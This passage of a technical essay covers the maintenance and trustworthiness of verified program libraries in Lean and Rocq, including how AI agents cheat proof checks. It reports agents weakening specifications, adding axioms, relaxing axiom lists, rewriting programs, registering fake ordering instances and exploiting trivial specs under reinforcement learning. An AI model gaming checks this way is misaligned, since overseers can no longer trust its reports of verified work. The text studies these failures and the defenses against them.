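A proved lemma adds even less than a definition, because T already proves it. It adds no facts in any vocabulary and only makes later proofs shorter. A bad lemma is one that later proofs can't use, perhaps because it assumes that a list is both ordered and unordered, or because it fits only the problem it came from. It can't make a result wrong, but it takes up space in the prompt. DreamProver went from solving 55 problems to solving 53 when it kept too many lemmas.

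A procedure needs no soundness check before it enters the library, because the kernel checks every proof the procedure produces. If the system learned its tactic for the permutation claim on version 1, the tactic fails on version 2, and the system loses time but accepts nothing false. The system must still check which axioms each proof uses, because a learned tactic could call native_decide.

An error in a compiled implementation is the hardest to notice. If the machine code attached to version 1 of "insert" drops duplicates, the lemma about permutations remains true because it concerns the definition, but the program users run behaves like version 2. Proofs that use native_decide can pick up the same error.

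Lean also lets a programmer register a faster function together with a proof that it equals the original. The kernel checks that proof like any other lemma, so it would reject a version that dropped duplicates, which would differ from the original at x = 3 and l = [1, 3]. The system no longer has to assume that the two functions agree, but it still relies on the compiler to translate the faster one correctly.

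## Versions, provenance and readability of learned abstractions

When the list synthesizer stored version 2 of "insert" under the old name, its proofs about version 1 stayed true, but the library no longer contained that version. Anyone who relies on the library then needs to know what changed, what each result depends on, and what the new function does. A library can provide one of these without the others, such as a complete change log for a function that nobody understands, or a clearly written function that rests on a false axiom.

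### What a change makes stale

*Proof Perplexity* (2026) describes a Lean declaration as a name, a type (for a theorem, its statement) and a term. When the kernel checks a new term, it looks up every name in it among the declarations it has already accepted, so it doesn't re-derive earlier results. Tracing these references finds everything a result depends on, and tracing them in reverse from a changed entry finds everything that needs another check.

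In the sorter, sort_perm and sort_ordered are the two halves of the specification. The entries on the right depend directly on the entry on the left:

```
insert          sort, insert_perm, insert_ordered
insert_perm     sort_perm
insert_ordered  sort_ordered
sort            sort_perm, sort_ordered
```

The kernel must recheck all five dependents against version 2. The definition of "sort" passes. The proof of insert_perm fails because the lemma is now false, and sort_perm fails with it. The lemma insert_ordered needs a new proof that covers the extra case x = h. With that proof in place, sort_ordered passes as written, because its proof uses only the statement of insert_ordered. The rest of the library keeps its guarantees without any work.

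Other edits reach less far, or further:

| Change | What the kernel must recheck | What a person must reread |
|---|---|---|
| New proof of insert_perm, same statement | The new proof | Nothing, unless the proof uses a new axiom |
| Faster code for "insert", same contract | Lemmas about the code, and any other proof that unfolds it | Nothing |
| Version 2, with a different contract | Everything that depends on "insert" | The new contract and every claim that relied on the old one |
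| New definition of "permutation" | Everything that mentions permutations | Every specification that mentions permutations |

### Names that keep their meaning

The trouble started because one name moved from one function to another. The programming language Unison avoids this by identifying each definition by a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from the content. According to Unison's *The big idea*, the function that adds 1 to a number looks something like this in storage:

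```
increment = (#arg1 -> #a8s6df921a8 #arg1 1)
```

The long code is the hash of the addition function. Since definitions refer to each other by hash, a function's hash fixes its exact code and all its dependencies. Names are labels that Unison stores separately. When a programmer fixes a bug, Unison computes a hash for the new definition, moves the name to it, and leaves the old definition in place.

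Suppose version 1 of "insert" has the hash #v1 and "sort" calls #v1. Learning version 2 creates #v2 and points the name "insert" to it, but "sort" still calls #v1 and returns [1, 3, 3]. Meanwhile, the set tasks can use #v2. To make "sort" use version 2, the system has to create a new "sort" with a new hash, which has no proof attached yet.

Unison type-checks each definition once and keeps the result in a cache that never goes out of date. A synthesizer could store kernel verdicts the same way, as long as each record includes the hash of the program, the hash of the statement with all its definitions, and the kernel version.

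Hashes can also protect human approvals. L3M, the harness whose agents write their own tools, keeps its state in Git, a version-control system that identifies stored files by their hashes. Only a person can approve a Makefile, the file of build instructions. Eisenach and colleagues describe the approval as a hash of the bytes the person read, so any later edit invalidates it.

Compiled code needs a separate check, because Lean finds a compiled library by name and doesn't verify that it came from the definitions in the theorem. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) uses hashes to make this check for a proof that relies on large compiled calculations. The project builds each compiled library into a directory named after the hash of its contents, and every batch of calculations records the hashes of the code it loaded. A script accepts a batch only if its recorded hashes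 match the build behind the final theorem. The project also reran about 1% of the batches in Lean's interpreter, which doesn't use the compiled library, and got identical results.

A hash shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. A faster "insert" with the same behavior gets a new hash, just as version 2 does. Retrained model weights also get a new hash, and a person comparing the two files sees only different numbers.

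### Upgrading or staying put

Proofs also depend on the tools that build them. *LeanFlow* (2026) defines a pinned environment as a Lean toolchain, a fixed revision of the mathematical library and the project's build configuration, and judges every check relative to it. Pinning makes a build repeatable, but eventually the project needs something from a newer version.

Lean Pool (Ilin, 2026) is an archive of 211 formalized mathematics projects, about 3.2 million lines in total, that AI agents maintain under a single version of Lean and Mathlib. For each upgrade, Ilin counted the projects whose unchanged source no longer compiled.

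| Upgrade of Lean | Projects | Failed to compile |
|---|---|---|
| 4.30.0-rc2 to 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 |
| 4.31.0-rc1 to 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 |
| 4.32.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 |
| 4.33.0-rc1 to 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 |
| 4.33.0-rc2 to 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 |
| 4.34.0-rc1 to 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 |

Agents repair the failing projects. After the last upgrade in the table, the whole archive built again, but only after follow-up work on the agents' first repairs.

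Very few of these failures mean that a theorem has become false. An upgrade reruns every proof script with new tactics and a new library, and a script can break even if the old proof term would still be valid. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), that release changed how far Lean looks inside definitions when it compares certain types, and the usual symptom is that a tactic stops applying a lemma it used to apply. *Growing Mathlib* (2025) describes Lean's deprecation system, which handles renamed lemmas gracefully but doesn't help when a file is renamed, because anything that imports the file under its old name fails to build before the system can help.

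A project that stays on an old release doesn't inherit corrections made since then, as Guu (2026) points out in *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized*. Those can include corrections to the kernel, since Lean 4.33.0 also fixed several soundness bugs. Upgrading becomes harder the longer a project waits.

Guu's own project connects the Monster, the largest sporadic finite simple group, to a classical function in number theory. It needed results from two libraries built for different versions of Lean, so the team had to update the older one. They then found that the libraries represented a central object, the Griess algebra, in different coordinates, and they had to define a translation and prove that it preserved the algebra's product and bilinear form. Guu concludes that a version bump is not a semantic repair, because a successful build shows that the new definitions fit together but not that they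 still mean what users relied on.

### Repairing proofs after a change

A proof can also break when the program changes but its behavior doesn't. Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, rewrote 185 small Lean programs into 458 variants and had Lean prove that each variant gives the same outputs as its original. They then rechecked the original correctness proofs against the variants, keeping the specification and proof byte-for-byte the same.

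One rewrite moves a function's body into a new helper that the function then calls. Nearly all the human-written reference proofs begin by unfolding the function's definition, which now exposes only the call to the helper. For this rewrite and a similar one, the average survival rate was 4.3% for the reference proofs and between 13.3% and 26.8% for proofs by three specialized models. Changing a single identifier repaired 51 of 54 eligible failures among the reference proofs and 58 of 85 among the models' proofs. The programs with reference proofs are typically one line long, so these figures may not carry over to large systems.

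Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report repair on a much larger scale. They used many Claude Code agents in parallel to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Their theorem is about the compiled binary, which has 8,725 machine instructions, so the C compiler is outside the trusted base. The proofs are about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, and the project took 102 days.

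When the binary is what gets verified, any source edit could require a lot of proof repair. Recompiling may change the instructions the compiler chooses and move functions to different addresses, which breaks proofs about code that nobody edited. Kaashoek and Zeldovich doubt that human proof engineers would want to fix all the proofs after every recompile, but an agent fixed them within several hours each time.

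They also had the agent build tools to make later repairs easier. Proofs now refer to addresses by symbolic names where possible, so moving a function doesn't invalidate them. One script generates the facts about each function's instructions from the binary, and Rocq checks these like any other file. Another script updates changed offsets throughout the proofs, so the agent doesn't have to reason about each broken step.

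The layout of the files limits how far a change spreads. Every function F has four:

- SpecF states what F must do.
- CodeF holds the facts about F's machine instructions.
- ProofF proves that those instructions meet SpecF, taking the specifications of the functions F calls as premises.
- LinkF supplies the proofs of those premises.

If a function's code changes but its specification doesn't, its callers' proofs still hold. Early in the project, one file held everything about a function, and agents often changed the specification to make the proof easier, sometimes until it guaranteed nothing. Keeping the specification in a separate file shows agents that they should leave it alone. The final theorem, which describes what appears on the console, provides a second defense. It doesn't mention the specifications of individual functions, so if an agent makes one too weak to support the final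 proof, Rocq rejects that proof.

Changing specifications took longer than any other part of the work. To prove that typing "echo hello world" prints "hello world", Kaashoek and Zeldovich had to strengthen the specifications of several system calls. They found the gaps one at a time, and each round took about an hour.

The sorter shows why a repair agent must not control the specification. Once "sort" adopts version 2, sort_perm can't be repaired, because the statement is false. An agent told only to make the build pass could weaken "the same elements, each as many times as before" to "the same elements", and everything would compile. *VerusWeave* (2026), a benchmark for repairing proofs about concurrent Rust programs, prevents this by letting agents change only the proof annotations, not the code or the specification.

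The limits have to be looser when the program itself needs fixing. The agent in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) changes a verified compiler and then updates its correctness proofs, even when the repair alters the formal description of what programs mean. The theorem may then have the same wording but a different meaning, so a person has to review the description again.

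### What a result rests on

During the xv6 project, an agent stuck on one function modified the operating system's code and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. Axioms are easy to find automatically, and the project's build lists the ones its final theorem depends on.

*Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) shows what Lean's command for listing axioms can report. For the paper's final theorem, the command lists Lean's three standard axioms and 1,215 more, one for each calculation that the project ran as compiled code. It lists no unfinished proofs or other assumptions, so a reader knows that the result rests on the kernel and the compiler.

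According to *Verifying deployed bytecode against executable EVM semantics* (2026), which concerns programs on the Ethereum blockchain, the command can miss axioms that a theorem reaches through imported inductive types. The project's own search, run from all 102,116 constants in its library, found only the three standard axioms.

A system that edits its own code could also edit the list of axioms it expects to find. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes an example from a project on a result in quantum complexity theory. The project's build stops if a major theorem uses an unexpected axiom, but one change relaxed the list of expected axioms to let an unfinished proof through. Another audit caught this 14 minutes later, and the project then restored the list and proved the missing lemma.

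Assumptions can also escape an axiom report by moving into the statement. An earlier unfinished proof in the same project became an explicit hypothesis of the theorem, which is a legitimate thing to do, but no axiom report lists hypotheses. In the sorter, the system could prove this for version 2:

(∀x, l. insert x l ~ x :: l) ⇒ ∀l. sort l ~ l.

The hypothesis is false for version 2, so the theorem proves nothing about any list. The kernel still accepts it and the axiom report is clean, so readers can discover the problem only from the theorem's statement.

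Lean Manifests, a 2026 proposal by Dean Foster, turns such reports into labels that ordinary readers can use. Eisenach, Foster and colleagues apply it to L3M. Each of the system's main claims gets a label showing whether it depends on the kernel alone, on compiled evaluation or on a named assumption. The program computes the label from the proof, so an author can't declare a better one. For instance, the claim that L3M can restore an edited file to its earlier contents depends on the kernel plus the assumption that Git returns the bytes it stored.

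Other kinds of provenance have to come from people or agents. The project cards in Lean Pool record authors, sources and whether humans or AI wrote the proofs (70 projects are human-written, 102 AI-written and 39 mixed). These labels help assign credit and trace mistakes to their source, but they don't indicate whether a theorem is true. LeanFlow records the passages of the original mathematical text that justify each generated declaration, which helps a reviewer compare the two.

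Enyedi (2026), in *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age*, proposes a similar discipline for ordinary software, where most components have no proofs. People would review each module and certify it at one of several assurance levels. Each module would carry a record of how it was built and a contract for its interface, and AI agents would assemble programs only from certified modules. Part of the motivation is the backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool on which nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages depend. The backdoor's author had spent a long time gaining the maintainers' trust.

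That case also shows the proposal's weak point, which is that certification is only as reliable as the certifiers. A second problem is that a self-modifying system can store more lemmas than people will review. A person could review DreamProver's small libraries, but nobody is likely to review the many thousands of lemmas that LEGO-Prover stored.

### Fully verified and still unreadable

A reader can know exactly what a theorem depends on and still misunderstand it. Guu imagines a library in which IsPrime(p) means that p is prime and greater than 3. The library can correctly prove that every such number leaves remainder 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who relies on the name will think the theorem covers 2 and 3, and later work can build on the mistake. Guu calls the result semantic debt.

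Documentation has the same weakness. The list synthesizer's description of "insert", that it puts a number in its place in an ordered list, fits both version 1 and version 2 because it leaves out how they treat duplicates, their only difference. The Ethereum project checks much of its documentation automatically, but its checks can't determine whether a sentence fairly summarizes its theorem, so readers have to treat the formal statement as the authority.

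Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, test descriptions another way. Their system writes a plain-English specification of a codebase, then rebuilds the code from that specification alone. If the rebuilt code behaves differently, the specification left something out or got it wrong. This test would catch the missing detail about duplicates if the comparison included a list with a repeated number. The system updates the specification along with the code so that the two continue to match.

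Lean Pool uses language models to review whether a project's formal statements match its advertised results, and the reviews have found mismatched statements and duplicate definitions. A typical review cost about $0.20 in the archive's early months. In a newer version of the service, which produced only six reports, the equivalent price was about $89. Ilin doesn't measure how often the reviews are right.

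To know what a theorem claims, a person has to read its statement and the definitions behind it, but not its proof. *MechAlign* (2026), an evaluation of whether formal projects match the papers behind them, includes a tool that collects these definitions. It starts from the statement and follows the definitions that give it meaning, skipping all proofs. For the specification of "sort", it would return the definitions of "ordered", "permutation", "sort" and "insert", but not the lemma insert_perm. Learned lemmas therefore add nothing to what a person has to read, but a learned definition does whenever a specification uses it.

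As Guu notes, the formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem mentions only positive integers, addition, powers and equality, so anyone can check the statement quickly, however long the proof is. The statement of the Moonshine theorem also takes one line, but it includes the Monster group and a vertex operator algebra, and their definitions are spread across two large libraries.

Most of the evidence on the use of learned libraries comes from models. In the LILO experiments, readable names and descriptions helped the model, and the full system with its documented library solved more tasks than the same model without a learned library, though only slightly more in string editing. Lean Pool is a more encouraging case, since Ilin reports that it was the most reused outside source in an audit of research-level formalizations. Its entries are complete, named results with explanations of what they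 prove, and people wrote much of the archive.

Verified libraries can also become less readable over time, because proof checking doesn't penalize it. To speed up checking, the xv6 agents replaced general proof automation with long, specialized arguments for each case. Kaashoek and Zeldovich accept this because nobody needs to read the proofs. They were less comfortable about the agents' notes. Near the end of the project, they asked an agent whether all the subprojects were finished, and it pointed them to a document noting that the crash-safety theorem was vacuous because it assumed a fresh disk after every crash. Neither researcher had read far enough through the notes' many irrelevant details to see the warning.

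Poor abstractions also slowed the agents down. The agents first specified the file system directly in terms of the bytes on the disk, but the specifications were so long and fragile that the agents couldn't finish the proofs. Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them define files, directories and the directory tree, and the agents then completed the work. The researchers had similar experiences with memory, interrupts and several other parts of the system, and concluded that agents are good at proofs but "not at all good at" introducing appropriate abstractions. Even if every intermediate result had passed the checker, the project would have stalled until someone who understood the file system reorganized the library.

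## When the specification does not say what was meant

Some of the agents that verified xv6 weakened a function's specification until it guaranteed nothing, and Rocq correctly accepted the resulting proofs. Premise 5, that the statement is the one people meant, therefore depends on work outside the kernel.

Suppose the list synthesizer's specification requires only that the output is ordered. Then this program passes:

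```
sort l = []
```

An empty list has no elements out of order, so the theorem is true and its proof takes one step. If the specification also requires the output to contain the same elements as the input, a program that always returns the empty list fails. But "sort" with version 2 of "insert" still passes if that requirement ignores how many times each element appears. Requiring the output to be a permutation of the input excludes both programs.

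### How a true theorem can miss the point

The simplest failure is a missing condition. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek et al., 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real bug reports from Python projects. In one report, a plotting library cut off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side to touch at least one. Without the second requirement, a program could return an enormous box for every plot and pass.

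People also leave speed out of specifications, as with the sorter that tries every rearrangement of its list. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 code repositories with specifications in Lean. One repository matches workers to jobs at the lowest total cost, and its reference solution is a fast but intricate algorithm of 409 lines. Three agent configurations replaced it with 164 lines that try every possible matching. Their program gives correct answers and is much easier to verify, but it is far too slow for practical use.

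A precondition that no input satisfies is worse, because it removes the whole guarantee. If Φ is always false, the statement ∀x. Φ(x) ⇒ Ψ(x, f(x)) is true of every program f. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that its fine-tuned models cheated most often by modifying the specification. In one example, a model deleted the keyword that introduces the postconditions, so Verus treated them as further preconditions and there was nothing left to prove.

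A model can also replace the whole statement with an easier one. Jones (2026), in *Bugs in LLM generated proofs*, calls it particularly insidious when a model rewrites a problem and proves the new version without showing that the two are equivalent. For the sorter, the model might prove the theorem only for lists with no repeated elements.

The last possibility is to keep the specification and alter the program. Banerjee and colleagues, who built SEVerA, took their example from *DafnyPro* (Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche, 2026). The model's task was to add proof hints to a finished Dafny program. Hints can go almost anywhere, so the model rewrote the whole program, and in one case it changed the starting value b := a + 1 to b := a. A proof of the changed program is not evidence that the original is correct. Earlier checkers missed some edits of this kind, which inflated the success rates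 published for older methods. DafnyPro uses Dafny's parser to strip the hints from the model's version and rejects it unless the rest is identical to the original.

Ye and colleagues found a subtler case, in which the program that runs differs from the one in the proof. The task was to find the lowest-weight path through a graph. An agent defined the function as "whatever number meets the specification", which Lean accepts but can't execute. The agent then attached a real algorithm as a fast replacement. The proof was trivial, and the compiled program agreed with the reference on all 20,440 test graphs. The algorithm may well have been correct, but nobody had proved anything about it. The benchmark now rejects such replacements in any implementation file that an agent can edit.

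### Systems that learn from what passes

A person who accepts a badly specified program has one bad program, but if a system learns from accepted programs, the same mistake also affects the programs it writes next.

Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck (2024), in *AlphaVerus*, met this problem early. Their system translates Dafny programs into Verus and adds successful translations to the examples in later prompts. The model translates the specifications too, so it can succeed by writing a weak one. Three filters guard against this:

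- A rule-based filter searches for features that make any program pass, such as the statement assume(false), which tells Verus to take a contradiction as given.
- A comparison filter asks a language model whether the translation matches the original in intent and structure.
- An exploit filter gives a model the specification and asks for simple, often trivial programs that satisfy it, such as one that returns an empty array. If any of 32 attempts passes, the system discards the translation.

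The exploit filter would probably reject the sorter's first specification, since the empty list satisfies it.

Aggarwal and colleagues also ran the system on 100 programs without the filters. One early translation used assume(false) and became an example for later ones, and soon they all used it. When the researchers blocked that statement, the model turned to trivial specifications and to a setting that permits infinite loops. With the filters on, the system translated 247 of its 562 source programs. Even these filters seem to have been too lenient. *ExVerus* (2026) found that many tasks in the Dafny2Verus dataset had preconditions or postconditions that were always true, and kept only 67 after a language model judged each task five times.

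Retraining a model's weights can have the same effect. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) rewarded a model whenever Dafny verified its program and gave a little credit for programs that only compiled. On tasks outside the training set, the average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1% of the maximum. Tan inspected logged outputs for five tasks. In one, about packing cowbells, the only postcondition was that the result is at least 0, so the model returned 0. In another, about the area of a farm, the specification contained a function that computed the answer, and the model called it, so the program is correct but is not evidence that the model can write programs.

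Tan next had a language model grade 2,334 Dafny tasks and kept the 1,149 with reasonably faithful specifications that didn't give away the solution and weren't trivial. Training on these raised the reward to a peak of 24.7%, but it fell to 9.7% by the end. A larger model that could make up to four attempts, using Dafny's error messages, did better, and its success rate rose from 5.4% to 31.1%.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) contains 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models met 82% of the specifications in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. In a random sample, the team found a handful of specifications with trivial solutions, and it deliberately kept some incomplete ones because repairing specifications is part of the job. The success rates therefore somewhat overstate how often models write the intended program, though the sample doesn't show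 by how much.

Training can also discourage weak specifications. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write specifications and gives no reward for a postcondition of "true" or a precondition of "false". Without that rule, an empty specification that verifies could get a higher reward than a serious attempt that fails, and the model would learn to write empty ones.

### Specifications that a model writes for itself

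Ma and colleagues tested how well Claude Opus 4.8 could write specifications for the 500 bug reports, given only each report and the code. Three language-model auditors then checked the specifications for faults, and an average of 56% passed across three verification systems.

Most of the other specifications were too narrow. A fix to a real repository often involves several functions, and in 42.5% of cases the model specified some of them correctly and left the rest unconstrained. Only 3.9% of the specifications failed because they allowed a faulty version of a function they did cover.

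The model resolved 85.0% of the issues without any specification. Writing its own specification and verifying against it made almost no difference (83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verification system), but giving it a correct one raised the rate to about 95%. Even for the issues it resolved, roughly half of the specifications it wrote failed the audit. In those cases the patch passed the project's tests, but the proof added little assurance. The auditors can also be wrong, so these rates are estimates.

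### When the library defines the words

In a self-modifying system, a specification can change without anybody editing it. The sorter's specification is

∀l. ordered (sort l) and sort l ~ l.

The library contains a definition of "ordered". Suppose the system starts on tasks about priority queues, which only require the smallest item to come first, and replaces that definition with a shorter one. Both definitions count lists with fewer than two elements as ordered.

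```
version 1:  ordered (x :: y :: t) = x ≤ y and ordered (y :: t)
version 2:  ordered (x :: t)      = x ≤ every element of t
```

A program that moves the smallest element to the front and leaves the others in order turns [5, 1, 4, 2] into [1, 5, 4, 2]. Under version 2, this list counts as ordered and is a permutation of the input, so the kernel accepts a proof that the program meets the specification. The kernel and the text of the specification have not changed, but the guarantee is now much weaker.

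This change is harder to notice than the new version of "insert", which made a theorem about "sort" false, so its proof failed. Every list ordered under version 1 is also ordered under version 2, so the correct "sort" still meets the specification. Its proof may need repair, but the repair will succeed. The first sign of trouble may be a new, faster "sort" that gives wrong answers.

Notation can cause the same problem even if the definition of "ordered" does not change. In Lean, the meaning of ≤ depends on an instance, a library entry that defines the symbol for a particular type. If several instances fit, Lean tries the one with the highest priority first. Ye and colleagues describe a cheat in which an agent adds an empty ordering for floating-point numbers with priority 2000, above the genuine one. The new ordering then applies throughout the repository, including in specifications the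 agent never touched. If such an instance made x ≤ y true for all x and y, every list would count as ordered, and a "sort" that returned its input unchanged would pass.

A statement that Lean has already translated into a term keeps the instance it was built with. But the specification's meaning can change if the system rebuilds it from its source text with the new instance available. Storing the translated statement, or a hash of it and its definitions, would let the system detect the change.

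A system can still learn better definitions under these conditions. It could keep the old definition for specifications and admit the new one after proving that they agree:

∀l. ordered₂ l ⇔ ordered₁ l.

Here no such proof exists, because [1, 5, 4, 2] is ordered only under version 2.

### What the proofs about lean-zip covered

zlib is a widely used library for compressing data. Ten AI agents built a version of it in Lean, called lean-zip, and proved results about it. One of the main theorems is that, for any data smaller than a gigabyte and any compression level,

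decompress (compress data level) = data.

This theorem alone would also hold for a compressor and decompressor that returned their input unchanged. The project's other proofs cover the compressed format and the checksum, among other things.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of lean-zip by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically varied inputs to find ones that make it fail. The blogger had a Claude agent do the work, after removing the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library so that the agent wouldn't give up early on code it knew to be verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, and also wrote 48 files by hand to imitate known attacks on zlib. It found two faults in 105,823,818 runs.

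The first is in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes. A 64-bit processor's arithmetic wraps around at 2^64, so if n is 2^64 − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The program then tries to read an enormous amount of data into those 23 bytes and can overwrite the memory beyond them. A 156-byte ZIP file with this false size recorded in it is enough to trigger the fault. When the post appeared, the fault affected every version of Lean and a fix was awaiting approval.

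The second fault is in lean-zip's archive parser, which requests as much memory as the file's header lists for the contents. A 156-byte file with a listed size of several exabytes makes the program run out of memory and crash. The ordinary unzip program first checks the listed size against the actual file. lean-zip has no theorems about its archive parser.

The fuzzers found no memory faults in the code compiled from lean-zip itself. This impressive result is partly due to Lean, whose ordinary code checks array bounds whether or not anyone proves theorems about it. Fuzzing for crashes also provides little evidence that the output is correct, which is what the theorems are about.

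The theorems are still true, because they are about lean-zip's definitions and neither fault is in those. The runtime, like Lean's compiler, is part of the trusted base for anyone who runs the program. The parser fault is a clearer failure of premise 5, because people who hear that a program is verified will probably assume that a malformed file can't crash it. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) calls such expectations implicit specifications, and its examples include freedom from crashes, endless loops and memory errors.

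### Keeping the specification out of reach

One response is to have people write the specification outside the system and then freeze it. Ye and colleagues mark the regions of each file that an agent may edit. Their grader copies only those regions into a fresh version of the repository, so edits elsewhere have no effect. *TLA-Verus* (2026) compares the structure of the submitted file with the original and requires the contracts, definitions and executable code to be identical. A separate check rejects any new marker that tells Verus to accept something unproved, even if a macro hides it. Lean's comparator tool also checks that a submitted theorem's statement matches a trusted copy.

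Freezing the text of a specification does not fix its meaning if the definitions it uses can change. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026), which evolves a set of tools for proof-writing agents, therefore keeps the imports and the statement fixed and forbids agents to add imports, because these can hide redefinitions. The harmful instances that Ye and colleagues describe are in regions that agents are allowed to edit, so the benchmark needs a set of rules and a language model judge to catch them, and neither is as reliable as a kernel.

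Freezing also preserves mistakes. Biyani and Dvijotham (2026), in *SpecGuard*, address this by deriving the requirements twice and looking for conflicts. One agent writes a Lean specification from the task description and the code, without access to the tests. Another translates the tests. The system then tries to prove

¬∃f. Spec(f) ∧ Test(f),

which means that no program can satisfy both. If a corrupted test demanded that sorting [3, 1, 3] give [1, 3], while the description called for an ordinary sort, the kernel could compute the specified answer, [1, 3, 3], and confirm the conflict.

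On repair tasks with deliberately corrupted tests, the system using GPT-5.6 Sol proved a conflict in 51.1% of cases. It wrongly reported no conflict in 8.1%, compared with 39.8% for a model that simply judged the task. It was inconclusive on about a third, and reported conflicts in 6.0% of the uncorrupted tasks. The proof covers only the two translations, so Biyani and Dvijotham audited by hand 60 certificates that had passed the kernel, and found that 52 were faithful to the original task and eight were not.

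### Testing the specification

A specification can also be tested by checking which programs it accepts. For the sorter, four programs are enough to separate three candidate specifications:

| Program | Result for [3, 1, 3] | Ordered | Ordered, same elements ignoring repeats | Ordered, permutation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns the empty list | [] | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Returns its input | [3, 1, 3] | Fails | Fails | Fails |
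| "sort" with version 2 of "insert" | [1, 3] | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| "sort" with version 1 of "insert" | [1, 3, 3] | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Ma and colleagues automatically test the reference specifications in their benchmark. Each specification must accept a correct fix and reject the original buggy code. They then change one operator at a time in the correct fix, such as < to ≤, and require the specification to reject most of the altered programs. Other models try to write wrong programs that the specification accepts. These tests work well because the team already has the correct fix, which a synthesizer doesn't have when it faces a new task.

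*VERINA* (2025) compares a model's specification with a trusted one, using examples of right and wrong outputs. It also tried using language models to prove that the two specifications agree, but the provers of the time were too often inconclusive to be a reliable measure.

Ye and colleagues use proofs to find faulty specifications. Their agents can prove that the reference program violates a specification, that no program can satisfy it, or that it contradicts another specification. The audit found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories, all since repaired. Sixteen came from a single repository, so the faults aren't all independent. All three kinds of proof detect specifications that demand too much. A specification that demands too little, such as "the output is ordered", would pass this audit because it is satisfiable and true of the reference program.

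### Are short specifications easier to check?

To meet the specification of "sort", a program's output must be in order and be a permutation of its input. People can check that these two conditions capture what was meant without reading the program or its proof, just as they can understand the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem without reading its proof. This is the usual defence of formal verification, but it holds only if the specification is short, its words have settled meanings, and the reader notices what is missing.

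Many specifications are long. Brun and colleagues note that a complete one often takes more code than the system it describes and can be almost as hard to validate. Ye and colleagues needed 2,705 specifications for 743 functions, nearly four for each. Some changes also don't fit specifications written as preconditions and postconditions. When Ma and colleagues extended their method to 266 larger tasks, 22 failed under every verification system because the fixes only renamed or moved code, or changed things that such conditions can't describe.

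Omissions in a specification are hard to find by reading, since every line present may be correct. The specifications that covered only some of the necessary functions had this fault. To find it, a reader has to know which functions the fix should involve, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write the fix.

Careful readers also miss errors in short statements. People had reviewed every specification in the benchmark by Ye and colleagues before the audit. Two of the specifications concerned a function that decodes Base64, a way of writing data as text. One required the function to accept the padding character "=", and the other required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in standard character order, which includes "=". Each looks reasonable alone, but no program can satisfy both.

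Another group of specifications compared the number of 1s in long strings of bits, and failed when the count was too large for a 64-bit number. The researchers' first correction was also wrong, and the second AI auditor rejected it. They then added a condition that limits the count, and had Lean check a proof that each corrected specification is true of the reference program.

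## Kernel bugs and results that bypass the kernel

A good specification guarantees nothing if the checker accepts an invalid proof that a program meets it. During 2026, several people used AI models to look for such failures in proof assistants. Their work tests premises 2, 3 and 4: that the kernel implements its logic correctly, that nothing counts as verified unless the kernel accepts it, and that the kernel runs as written.

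### Proofs of "False" in Rocq

In March 2026, searches with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 found seven proofs of "False" in Rocq. Any one of them could be used to "verify" a sorting program that always returns the empty list.

Public vulnerability records from the same year describe bugs of this kind. Red Hat (2026) lists one in the guard checker, the part of Rocq that allows a recursive function only if it calls itself on smaller arguments. The checker missed cases where a recursive function passed itself to a second recursive function, which then called it on an argument that was not smaller. This made it possible to define a type equal to its own negation, and "False" follows from that. Version 9.2.0, released on March 30, contains the fix (Rocq, 2026). The MetaRocq project's verified checker would not have ruled out this bug, because its correctness theorem assumes that the test for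 recursive definitions works.

OSV's *CVE-2026-72714* describes another bug, which still had no fix in August. Rocq sorts types into levels, called universes, to stop a type from containing itself, even indirectly. The kernel stopped enforcing a constraint between two of these levels, so a known paradox can be used to derive "False".

In both cases, Rocq's command for listing a proof's assumptions reported none. This was accurate only in that the proofs added no axioms. The error was in the kernel that checked them.

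### A false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean proof, produced with AI assistance, that the conjecture is false. The proof contained no placeholders, and Lean's kernel accepted it.

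Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of "False" and reported it as bug 14576. According to de Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the first fix came one hour after the report. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) dates the corrected release to the same day.

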